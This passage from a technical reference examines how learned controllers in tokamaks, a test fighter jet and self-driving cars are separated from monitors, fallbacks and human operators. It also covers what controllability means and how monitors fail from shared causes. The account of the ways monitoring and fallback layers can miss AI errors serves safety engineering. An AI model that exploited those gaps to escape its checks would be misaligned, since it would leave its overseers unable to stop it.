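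In the first demonstration, the network raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 centimetres and reduced the current to 70 kiloamperes for a safe shutdown. The root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current and 0.75 centimetres for the shape, against target accuracies of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The method that reconstructs the plasma's outline is accurate only to about 1 centimetre. In later runs, the network produced more difficult shapes, including two separate plasmas that it held in the vessel together for 200 milliseconds.

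Degrave and colleagues describe no failed run, so their paper can't show how TCV would have recovered from one. They applied the operating limits during training. Whenever the network broke one, such as the maximum coil current, the simulation stopped and the network received a large penalty. This taught the network to stay within the limits, which is different from having a separate program enforce them. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, note that the control system doesn't compute the score when the network runs the real machine. The training penalty therefore can't stop a bad command during an experiment.

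The 2022 paper acknowledges that the network might cause a disruption. For tokamaks that can't tolerate one, it recommends a protection layer such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, which blocks or shuts down equipment when a limit is exceeded.

A fallback would have to be very fast. In the most unstable plasma of the 2022 experiments, small vertical displacements grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected displacement would double every half a millisecond. One of 1 millimetre would reach 16 millimetres after 2 milliseconds and, at the same rate of growth, 27 centimetres after 4 milliseconds. No person could take over in that time. An automatic fallback would need to act within a few tens of control cycles, before the plasma left its recoverable region.

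### What later fusion experiments changed

Researchers elsewhere also used a handover but changed how much control they handed over. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested learned controllers on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Every 250 microseconds, the neural network reads magnetic and coil measurements and sends commands to the devices that set the voltages of 18 shaping coils. It can override the standard shape controller mid-experiment, so the team could test it at the end of other researchers' runs without disturbing their work.

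DIII-D's standard control system also has a faster loop that corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second. This loop can stay on while the network controls the shape, and the control system adds their commands together. In the first test, the loop supported the network. In the next, the researchers switched it off partway through, and the quality of control did not noticeably change. One run can show that the network is able to stabilise the plasma alone, but it cannot show how often the network would fail.

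The same run also went outside the training conditions, because the plasma had more heating than the example used in training. The network kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power plant could define a narrow range of normal operation and treat everything outside it as a failure that activates machine protection. A monitor would then have to detect from the measurements that the plasma had left this range, since the network's commands might still appear normal.

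A second generation of controllers handled changes in heating better. Over 11 runs, one of these controllers kept the plasma's edge less than 1.2 centimetres from its target on average in most cases. The vertical position of the X-point, where the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge cross, was harder to control, with errors of up to about 4 centimetres in most cases. These figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each controller's time in control, to exclude transient effects. They therefore provide little evidence about the handover, when the two controllers are most likely to disagree.

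A gradual handover can soften the switch between controllers. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a run in which a Chinese team's learned controller worked alongside the conventional one from 1,600 to 2,000 milliseconds after the start, with a 30-millisecond transition at each end. The conventional controller's return was therefore scheduled and did not depend on anyone detecting a fault.

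Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used a learned controller only to keep the plasma at the right height. Loss of vertical control had caused 77% of the 95 disruptions in an earlier series of 251 runs on the same machine. The learned controller took over in more than ten runs and kept the plasma stable while in command. In seven representative runs, its average error was typically between 1 and 5 millimetres, about as good as the conventional controller's, and it drove the coil less hard.

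The conventional controller on EXL-50U is an imperfect fallback, though, because it would struggle to control the plasma if the learned controller failed in one of the more demanding "divertor" shapes. It usually holds simpler plasmas to within millimetres, but divertor plasmas commonly keep oscillating by around 5 centimetres under its control.

#### A layer of conventional control on TCV

The largest change to the division of control came on TCV itself, where Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) put conventional controllers between the network and the coils in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*. Five of the team had also worked on the 2022 controller.

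The new network receives the desired shape of the plasma and estimates of its internal state, and outputs the coil currents that should produce that shape. Conventional controllers then work out the voltages needed to reach those currents, and control the plasma's position and total current. The new network's problem is simpler than that of the 2022 network, which had to do all of this itself.

This lets engineers clamp excessive current requests before they affect the coils. The conventional controllers also act on fast plasma movements that the network may be too slow to correct. But they can't detect whether currents within the limits produce the right shape, so the network could still distort the plasma without exceeding a limit.

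On examples excluded from training, the network's median error was about 18 amperes per coil, and 95% of errors were below about 56 amperes. TCV's operators accept measurement errors of a few tens of amperes. In the first experiments, the overall shape error was about 7 millimetres once the plasma had reached its intended form. The radial position, which had its own feedback loop, was off by about 1 millimetre.

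The new design had mixed results against other controllers. For a symmetric plasma with two X-points, it balanced the plasma better than both the standard controller and a specialised one that ran 10,000 times a second but relied on a simplified measurement. For an asymmetric plasma, it beat the standard controller but did worse than one that measured and corrected the shape directly. The network has no direct feedback on the shape, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding some.

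The separation also makes the network easier to replace. The network approximates an existing physics program that is too slow to run in real time. If a faster version of that program became available, engineers could use it instead without changing the conventional controllers. In the 2022 design, by contrast, the same network weights encode both the physics and the control strategy.

In one experiment with the new design, TCV run 87970, the machine protection system caused a disruption that ended the run. The researchers had written a small program to monitor how much magnetic flux remained for driving the plasma current. When the flux ran low, the program correctly began to end the run early by giving the network a new series of shapes and reducing the requested current. The current fell rapidly but in a controlled way. The protection system's disruption detector misidentified this fall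 as a disruption. The system then disabled hardware, and the plasma disrupted.

Both parts worked as designed. The detector could not distinguish a planned shutdown from the fault it was built to detect, and disabling the hardware removed the control that was keeping the plasma stable. As with the laboratory pendulum, cutting the power does not bring a tokamak to a gentle stop.

To prevent a repeat, engineers could end runs more slowly, but the remaining flux might then run out first. They could have the control system signal a planned shutdown to the detector, but a fault in the control system might then send a false signal and disable the detector when it was needed. A detector that also measured the plasma's shape or position might avoid both problems, but it would be more complicated. Whichever they chose, they would have to re-examine the protection when they added a new capability to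 the AI's side of the system.

### A fighter aircraft flown by learned agents

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses as an in-flight simulator, an aircraft whose computers can make it handle like a different one. This makes it convenient for testing AI. An F-16 pilot's controls send electrical signals to flight computers, which move the control surfaces, so an agent can supply commands without a mechanical connection to the stick. ("Agent" here means a learned model that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres.)

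DARPA, the US defence research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme by training agents for simulated dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their agents onto the X-62A in early December 2022 and flew it several times over several days. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that four companies took part. If one aircraft could fly four companies' agents within days, its interface presumably didn't depend on any one agent's inner workings.

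The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The team started with defensive manoeuvres, and by September 2023 an agent was flying the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

Such rapid changes make the flights harder to use as evidence of reliability, because the flights tested a series of different software versions. Even 21 flights with the same software and no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The total of 100,000 lines also doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the software that has to contain their errors, and changes to that software would need more scrutiny.

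Test pilots were the aircraft's protection against a misbehaving agent. The Aviationist (2026), reporting on later tests of missile-evasion software, explains that the X-62A flies with test pilots who can disengage the agent if necessary. The pilot therefore serves as both safety monitor and fallback controller.

People are good at noticing unexpected problems, but they need time. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of 300 metres per second and the pilot needs 2 seconds to recognise a mistake and take over, the aircraft will be 600 metres closer before the recovery begins. The test must therefore start with enough distance for the reaction and the recovery manoeuvre, just as the braking example had to allow for a slow monitor. In the air, a pilot can judge a fixed minimum distance more easily than whether an agent's next turn will be safe.

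Edwards Air Force Base describes the dogfights as proof that "using non-deterministic artificial intelligence safely is possible within aerospace." The dogfights show that a learned agent can fly a full-size fighter in difficult manoeuvres with pilots on board. But to learn how much of the safety came from the pilots, an assessor would need to know how often they disengaged an agent, why, and what would have happened if they had waited.

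The Air Force has since given the aircraft other tasks. In tests that Army Recognition calls Have Remy, the task was evading missiles rather than dogfighting. DefenseScoop reports 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights, in which the agents used live data from an infrared sensor. Live data adds a source of error, because an agent that flies well can still head for the wrong place if the sensor data about the target is wrong or the software misinterprets it.

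### Road vehicles with a second stack

A test pilot can watch one aircraft for a whole flight, but a car company may have thousands of vehicles on the road, so it matters a great deal whether the company expects a person to take over. In Level 2 driver assistance, the driver supervises the car and remains responsible for it. At Level 4, the car drives itself within defined conditions and must reach a safe state without human help.

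The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, which NVIDIA describes as having two "stacks", or complete sets of driving software. An end-to-end stack, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions, does most of the driving. A conventionally engineered safety stack runs beside it to provide redundancy and "guardrails". NVIDIA states that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution.

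A design that runs two stacks in parallel also needs a rule for how they divide control. If the learned stack plans to move into the next lane and the classical stack detects a motorcycle there, the classical stack could veto the lane change, replace it with its own plan, or brake only if a collision became imminent. The first two would prevent the manoeuvre, while the third might act only after the car had started to cross the line. Since all three can be described as "parallel", anyone making a safety argument would have to state which one applies and how quickly it acts.

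The CLA system offers what Just Auto calls Level 2++ driver assistance, which can drive from one point to another under supervision. "Level 2++" is an industry label, not an official category. The driver is still the final fallback and is supposed to notice the motorcycle if both stacks miss it.

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz also plan to use the arrangement without a driver. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes a future robotaxi version of the S-Class with Level 4 software and the same two kinds of stack. The classical stack would then have a harder job, even if its code didn't change. There would be no driver to handle whatever it missed, and after it rejected the learned stack's plan, it or another system would have to bring the car to a safe place.

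The CLA has received a top award from Euro NCAP, an independent body that tests new cars for safety. According to NVIDIA, the car's active safety features contributed to the result. The award is independent evidence about the whole car, including how well its structure protects people in a crash, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of having two stacks. To test that benefit, engineers could deliberately introduce faults into the learned stack, such as a missed pedestrian or a sudden steering command, and record how often the classical stack intervened in time. They would also need to count its unnecessary interventions in normal traffic.

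### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a different arrangement, in which a second system checks the plans of the first. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the flow of data in the underlying model:

1. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data and identifies objects. It is designed for quick reactions.
2. Another part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. For example, it can recognise a burning vehicle ahead and suggest another route even if the lane is physically clear.
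3. A third part, the "World Decoder", predicts what other road users will do and generates possible trajectories, the paths the car could follow over the next few seconds. It also produces signals for checking those trajectories.
4. A separate validation layer on board checks the trajectories.

The vision-language model is too slow to steer the car in real time, so it provides hints while the faster part keeps reacting. If a hint about the burning vehicle arrives a second late, the car may miss a turnoff, but it can still brake.

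Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the validation layer in more detail. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against traffic laws and hard physical limits, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Unlike the trusted part of a Simplex design, the layer uses AI, including techniques from reinforcement learning.

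An AI-based check can recognise problems that a simple rule would miss. For example, whether a car should give way at a busy junction depends on what the other drivers are doing, which a fixed distance threshold doesn't take into account. But the more the check depends on learned judgement, the more evidence engineers need that the check itself is reliable. They could reduce the amount of evidence needed by having plain code enforce the physical limits and using AI only for the rest. A few lines of code can calculate whether a planned turn requires more grip than the tyres have.

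Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but it may be only partly so. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the same model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that model overlooks a pedestrian, a check that relied only on those signals could accept a path through the pedestrian. A validation layer that processed the lidar data itself might catch the mistake.

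Waymo also doesn't explain what the car does after a rejection. It might switch to a second trajectory that has passed the check, or make a controlled stop.

Waymo's safety figures cover the whole vehicle. In 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, the company reported over ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles, far more than the other systems here. This record matters to passengers however the software works, but the figures come from the company and can't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented. The record could be the same whether the layer prevented a crash every day or rarely intervened because the main model was excellent.

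### The case for a single learned system

Among these examples, Degrave and colleagues make the most detailed case for giving control to a single network. Their network replaced several controllers that engineers had to design not to interfere with one another. It also removed the need for a separate program to reconstruct the plasma's shape during the run. To hold two plasmas at once, the researchers mainly had to change the starting conditions in the simulator and the score used in training. They think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only with a lot of work on new estimators and controllers.

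The argument is similar for driving. A modular system might pass the planner a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The list may include a pedestrian standing still 12 metres away but omit that she is looking at her phone and leaning towards the road. An end-to-end system can learn to use such details even if no engineer decided in advance that they matter. Training the parts together also adjusts the perception part directly in response to driving errors, whereas engineers who train each part separately may improve a part's score without improving the driving.

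Waymo accepts much of this. It found that collections of specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, became impossible to maintain as the system grew, and it now prefers a few large models that can learn from more data. It also trains its main model end to end, but it rejects a pure end-to-end design that turns camera images straight into steering commands, because engineers can't easily find out how such a system reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argued in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

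Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. As Axios points out, its long head start is worth more if self-driving needs years of engineering, while newer rivals benefit if better models and more data provide a shortcut. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence beyond the companies' own accounts.

Developers can train a driving system end to end and still let a separate component overrule it. NVIDIA's design puts an end-to-end stack beside a classical one, and Waymo's model passes its trajectories to a validation layer. The disagreement that matters for safety is whether any separate component should have the authority to overrule the main system.

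The main argument against giving the checker authority to intervene is that it will sometimes do so wrongly, for example by braking hard for steam from a manhole. As the learned system improves, the checker will be wrong in a larger share of their disagreements. Interventions could eventually do more harm than good on average, and engineers would then need to make the checker more accurate or restrict it to the clearest dangers.

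Without a checker, however, all the evidence has to come from the learned system. To show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one serious failure per 100 million miles, an unchanged version of the system would have to drive about 300 million miles without any. Waymo's entire fleet had not driven that far by August 2026, and Waymo retrains its models along the way. A company with a new end-to-end model would have to start with much less evidence, or argue that results from earlier versions and simulation apply to the new one.

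### The five answers side by side

| System | What feeds the AI | What activates it | What integrates its output | What takes over | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022 | 92 magnetic and current measurements, plus targets | A preset handover time, then a 100-microsecond cycle | The control system passes 19 voltages to the power supplies | The authors advise a fallback or interlock where disruptions are intolerable | Errors of 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm in the first demonstration |
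| DIII-D, 2025 | Magnetic and coil measurements | An override during the run, then a 250-microsecond cycle | The control system adds the network's commands to those of the vertical loop, if it is on | The conventional vertical loop can stay on as a support | Average shape error mostly below 1.2 cm for one controller |
| TCV, 2026 | Target shapes from ordinary code, and estimates of the plasma's state | A handover after the early part of the run | Conventional controllers turn target currents into voltages | Machine protection can disable hardware | About 7 mm shape error; one disruption caused by the protection system |
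| X-62A | Live infrared data in the later interception tests | Developers load the agent before the flight | The aircraft's flight computers | Test pilots on board | 21 flights by September 2023, then 27 interceptions in eight later flights |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | The car's sensors | The driver switches on the assistance | Two parallel stacks, one learned and one classical | The driver, with the classical stack as a guardrail | A top Euro NCAP award for the whole car |
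| Waymo | Cameras, lidar, radar and maps | It runs throughout a driverless trip | A validation layer checks every trajectory | The validation layer blocks unsafe trajectories; Waymo doesn't specify the replacement | Over 200 million driverless miles; the company reports over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes |

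## Does separation make an AI system controllable?

Separation lets a control element stop or overrule an AI component. This directly satisfies only one of the three senses in which engineers use "controllable", the one in a 2024 specification for AI systems, which requires that a human or another external agent can intervene. In control theory, a machine is controllable if its inputs can steer its state. In road-vehicle safety, a hazardous event is controllable if people can avert harm after a fault.

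### Three meanings of controllability

Control theorists ask whether the inputs can take a machine from any state to any other in a finite time. Suppose a machine follows the linear equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x lists its n state variables and u lists its inputs. Kalman's rank condition is that the machine is controllable exactly when

rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

For the shuttle on a straight road, the state is its position and speed, and the input is its acceleration. The acceleration changes the speed directly and, through the speed, the position. The matrix therefore has rank 2, so the shuttle is controllable. This holds whether a neural network or ordinary code chooses the acceleration, so separation does not affect the shuttle's controllability.

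The rank condition also ignores the limits of the motor and brakes. A control element that could only brake would never get the shuttle moving, and no real brakes could stop it within 10 centimetres. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add that controllability in this sense relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. Engineers have an equation for how the shuttle responds to its brakes, but not for what its network will output in an unfamiliar scene.

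Road-vehicle engineers use the word "controllability" when they assess the risk of a fault. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines it, following the standard ISO 26262, as the ability to avoid a specified harm through timely reactions of "the persons involved", possibly with support from external measures. These people can include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle. If the shuttle's brakes failed on a slope, its passengers would have no controls to use. A pedestrian might step aside, but one facing the other way might not see it coming.

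Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the controllability of each hazardous event from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). They combine this rating with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to set how strict the safety requirements are. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) predicts that the rating will rise to C3 for most vehicles that drive themselves, because the person on board may be unable to take over. An external control element could brake reliably without improving this rating, because the rating is based on what people do. According to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (Shah and Ibarra, 2025), engineers who can't rely on a human must either treat the event as uncontrollable or depart from the standard.

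The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in the system's functioning. Of the three definitions, this is the closest to what an external control element provides.

### The TS 8200 vocabulary in the shuttle

ISO/IEC treats a controllable AI system as a "system of systems", in which one part implements the AI and another implements controllability. In the shuttle, these parts are the obstacle network and the control element. A remote operator can also act as a controller.

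| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | An authorised human or another external agent that performs a control | The control element, or the remote operator after a handover |
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply control | The mailbox for camera frames, the step that accepts or discards a report, and the brake input |
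| Span of control | The control points available for a specific purpose | For an emergency stop, the brake input and the switch for drive power, but not the steering |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points, perhaps with a confirmation | The operator takes over steering and speed, and a light confirms it |
| Disengagement | A controller releases a set of control points | The control element stops sending steering and speed commands |
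| Transfer of control | The change from one controller to another | The operator's engagement together with the control element's disengagement |
| Cost of control | The resources spent and the effects on the surroundings | The time and energy a stop takes, a passenger who stumbles, and a cyclist behind who has to brake |

Transferring control to an operator does not by itself slow or steer the shuttle. If the operator takes over at 5 metres per second and does nothing for a second, the shuttle travels another 5 metres. If the control element releases control before the operator takes over, neither can brake in between, but if the operator takes over first, the two may send conflicting commands. A designer can avoid both problems by transferring only steering and normal speed control, while the control element keeps the emergency brake throughout.

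The introduction to TS 8200 states that it "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling." A shuttle whose only controller is a program could therefore be controllable in this sense, even if no person could intervene. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. It provides switches and signals that a person could use, but a company still has to give someone the authority, training and time to use them. (Some laws require human oversight, which is a separate question.)

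### What separation adds

TS 8200 sets two conditions for controllability. The system has to represent its states to a controller, and it has to accept and execute the controller's instructions. An external control element can satisfy both conditions at the boundary of the AI component, without changing the network inside.

Suppose instead that the shuttle's network drove the motor and brakes directly, and an operator's stop command was one more input to it. The network would have to interpret the command correctly every time, and if its software froze, the command would have no effect. ISO/IEC calls this an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system can't listen for or execute feasible control instructions.

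A separate control element keeps the shuttle under control when the network freezes, although the network itself remains out of control. The control element stops using the network's reports and applies the brakes. It can do this whatever the network outputs, and even if the network isn't running. This is the strongest argument for separation, because the control element can stop the shuttle even when engineers don't know what has gone wrong inside the AI component.

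Controllability depends on having control points that the AI component doesn't manage. The miniature car's brake button doesn't meet this condition because its signal passes through the computer that runs the network. Engineers can check for such dependencies by freezing the AI component's computer or cutting its power, then trying every control point that is supposed to stop the machine.

Separation also lets the controller observe the AI system, because the control element handles every frame that goes in and every report that comes out. It can therefore tell whether a report is late, missing or physically impossible. TS 8200 accepts either internal parameters or observable characteristics as a representation of the system's state, so the controller doesn't need access to the network's internals. The standard also classes uncertain states as unsafe. By the same principle, the shuttle stops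 after three missing reports, even though the road may be clear.

Drawing a boundary around the AI component does not by itself make a machine safer. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a quality inspector. A manager could describe the inspector as part of the system or as outside it, and the same defective products would get through either way. They argue that when an external system controls the output, engineers should evaluate both systems together.

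### What separation does not add

A record of inputs and outputs doesn't explain the outputs. If the network reports a clear road when there is a van in the frame, engineers can see that the network was wrong but not why. It may have classified the van's white side as sky, or it may never have learned to recognise vans from that angle. The reason determines which other scenes are dangerous. Engineers can investigate the network with other tools, but those tools don't require the network to be separate.

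The control element also can't direct the network to a better output. It can send another frame, restart the network or switch to a different one. It can give the network the van's position only if it has found the van by other means, and then it no longer needs the network's output. Engineers can retrain the network later, but that won't help the shuttle in the current control cycle.

Separation also cannot create a safe state. The shuttle can usually stop, but a tokamak plasma and the laboratory pendulum need continuous control. Even a machine that can stop may be in a place where stopping is unsafe. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to show this in a safety assessment. Three of the paper's six authors work for Torc Robotics, which belongs to Daimler Truck.

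Shinde and colleagues' measure, transferability, describes whether a driverless vehicle can hand over to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. The classes run from T0, a seamless handover to fully redundant equipment, to T3, no achievable fallback. The researchers compare the class the designers claim with the class that tests support for a particular fault and type of road. Suppose the designers claim T1 for the shuttle because it can pull over after a camera failure. On a narrow bridge it can only stop in its lane, which might be T2. The designers would then have to qualify the claim, collect more evidence or keep the shuttle off such bridges.

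The proposal focuses on what the machine can do in a particular place, which a diagram of its software can't show. Engineers would still have to set thresholds of acceptable performance for each kind of vehicle and road.

### Why restraining is easier than directing

A few lines of code can stop a shuttle whose neural network has millions of parameters. The law of requisite variety, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), helps explain why a simple element can restrain a complex system but would have difficulty directing it. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities, and cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

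Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance selects a row, a regulator responds by selecting a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator can then produce the same outcome for at most three disturbances, one with each response. For nine disturbances, there must be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. With variety measured in logarithms, the general rule is

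V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. The regulator can hold the outcome constant only if it has enough different responses.

Directing the shuttle resembles this game. Suppose the shuttle can meet 16 situations at a junction, and each calls for a different path. A control element with only four stored paths can choose correctly in at most four of these situations, because each path is correct in only one. The disturbances have a variety of 4 bits and the responses have a variety of 2 bits, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 2 bits, which means at least four different outcomes. To direct the shuttle correctly every time, the control element would need all 16 paths and a way to recognise all 16 situations.

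Restraining is easier because one response can work in many situations. If the shuttle brakes, it ends up stationary in all 16, provided it has room to stop. Ashby covers this case with an extra term. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the rule becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − log k

For braking, k is 16, so log k is 4 bits and the lower limit on the variety of outcomes falls to zero. The control element needs only one response. In one of Ashby's tables, two responses are enough to produce the same outcome for all five disturbances, because one response produces it for four of them.

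The same reasoning applies to the network's errors. The network might place an obstacle at thousands of different wrong distances, and correcting each report would require knowing the correct distance. The control element can respond to all of these errors in the same way, by discarding the report and braking.

This advantage has two limits. First, the control element still has to detect when braking is needed. Ashby shows that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can receive as information, so a control element that measures only the distance straight ahead can't react to a child on the pavement. Second, a single response works only if it leads to an acceptable outcome in almost every situation. In the TCV tokamak, different plasma movements need different coil voltages, so a fallback also needs many responses, and restraining the network is nearly as difficult as controlling the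 plasma.

Some critics doubt that the law of requisite variety is really a law. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss options. Ashby wrote that it owes nothing to experiment, because it is a statement about the possible arrangements in a table. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the popular version, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. It gives the counterexample of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by moving randomly either more or less.

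These objections don't weaken the case for a simple control element. Braking, like the bacterium's strategy, works because many situations lead to the same acceptable result. But engineers have to establish this for each machine, because it doesn't follow from the law.

### Handing control to a person

A person can recognise far more situations than a few lines of code can, and can choose a new path around an obstacle instead of just stopping. But people are slow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) uses the term "temporal variety" for the ability to sense and respond often enough. Its example is a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which couldn't keep a room comfortable however powerful its heater was. A remote operator has more possible responses than the control element but fewer chances to use them.

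Researchers have measured the delay mainly in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Takeover time therefore excludes the time the driver then needs to make the car safe.

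The review cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle would travel 13.6 metres in that average time. The obstacle in the control cycle at the start of this reference was 14 metres away, so an operator with an average takeover time would start to brake with 40 centimetres left, not counting delays in the video link.

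Takeover times also vary widely. In one experiment with young drivers who had no other task, the mean rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the mean was only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues caution that results from simulators and real cars can differ substantially. Within a single study, usually most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a time limit based on the mean is too short for the slowest drivers. In one study of takeovers that weren't urgent, individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

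Asking for help earlier gives drivers more time, but they may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long the particular driver will need and adding a margin. The safety of the handover would then depend on another prediction, so the machine would still need a fallback in case the driver took longer than expected.

Danger can also keep growing after a person takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines recordings of ordinary drivers using systems that assist with steering and speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than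 in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This shows that a transfer of control doesn't end the danger, so the shuttle's control element should keep checking distances after the operator takes over and should still be able to brake. It doesn't show that the drivers made matters worse. They may have taken over because the gap was shrinking, and nobody knows what would have happened if the system had stayed in control.

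The operator also needs to know several things before acting:

- where the shuttle is, how fast it is moving and what is around it
- why the control element asked for help
- which control points the operator now has, and which the control element has kept
- what the shuttle will do if the operator does nothing

Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that supervisors need to understand a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to change. Without this understanding, a supervisor may do no more than approve the system's decisions, while the company records that a human was in charge.

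For the shuttle, a better design is to stop first and then ask for help. If the operator takes 20 seconds to understand the scene, the passengers are delayed but nobody is in more danger, as long as the shuttle has stopped in a suitable place. The rover in the corridor works this way, since a person has to confirm before the network can drive again. If a machine can't stop safely, an automatic fallback has to keep it stable until the person is ready.

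### When the cycle is too fast for a person

Even the shortest mean takeover time in the review, 0.69 seconds, spans about 170 control cycles of the laboratory pendulum and 6,900 of the TCV controller, so neither training nor a better display would let a person check each command. Manheim and Homewood make the same point about a car engine's fuel injection, which engineers control with limits they define in advance.

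People can therefore set limits beforehand or review what happened afterwards. Manheim and Homewood count the first as control, because it can prevent a failure, and the second as oversight. While the machine is running, a person can't supervise the individual cycles but can still make slower decisions, such as whether the shuttle should continue its route in heavy rain.

For the shuttle, engineers would set the top speed, the stopping distance, the longest wait for a report and the weather in which it may operate. The control element then applies these human decisions in every cycle. Aviation already specifies altitudes, speeds and weather conditions for automatic flight guidance in a similar way. But the engineers have to anticipate the situations in which the limits will apply. A stopping distance calculated for a dry road will be too short on ice, and no operator will have time to correct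 it once the shuttle starts to slide.

Engineers can find such mistakes by reviewing the reports afterwards, but the volume of data makes this difficult. At ten reports a second, the shuttle's network produces 288,000 reports in an eight-hour day. If the control element rejects one in 10,000, an engineer has about 29 rejections to examine, which is manageable. But these don't include any wrong reports that the control element accepted. The engineer should also examine near misses and a random sample of accepted reports, and compare them with an independent source such as a lidar recording.

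A review can't undo a collision, so it's most useful when it leads to a new limit before the same error causes harm again. The engineers also have to review the limits when the shuttle's use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone on board can drive if rain blocks the sensors. The plan would no longer work if the car started carrying children on their own, even with the same software.

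## How can a separated system still fail?

Separation protects people only if the rest of the machine still works when the AI component is wrong. The monitor and the fallback controller may fail from the same cause as the AI, or the monitor may not detect the AI's error. The control element may also fail to deliver a correct result to the brakes, or select a "safe" state that is dangerous in that situation.

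### Causes that affect both parts

The shuttle's network and its monitor can fail together whenever they depend on the same thing:

| What they share | How both can fail | Defence | Limit of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mud on the lens hides a pedestrian from both | A different type of sensor, such as lidar | Fog and heavy rain can affect both sensors |
| Clock | The clock stops, so old reports look new and the timeout never expires | A watchdog with its own clock | It may not notice a clock that is only slightly wrong |
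| Power supply | A voltage drop stops both computers | Spring-loaded brakes that engage when power is lost | This suits only machines that can stop safely |
| Requirement | Engineers calculate every stopping distance for a dry road | A second team works out the limits independently | Both teams may rely on the same incomplete list of hazards |

Separate computers don't help with a mistaken requirement, because engineers can program the same wrong stopping distance into both. (Programs that share memory can also delay each other, as the section on deadlines explained.)

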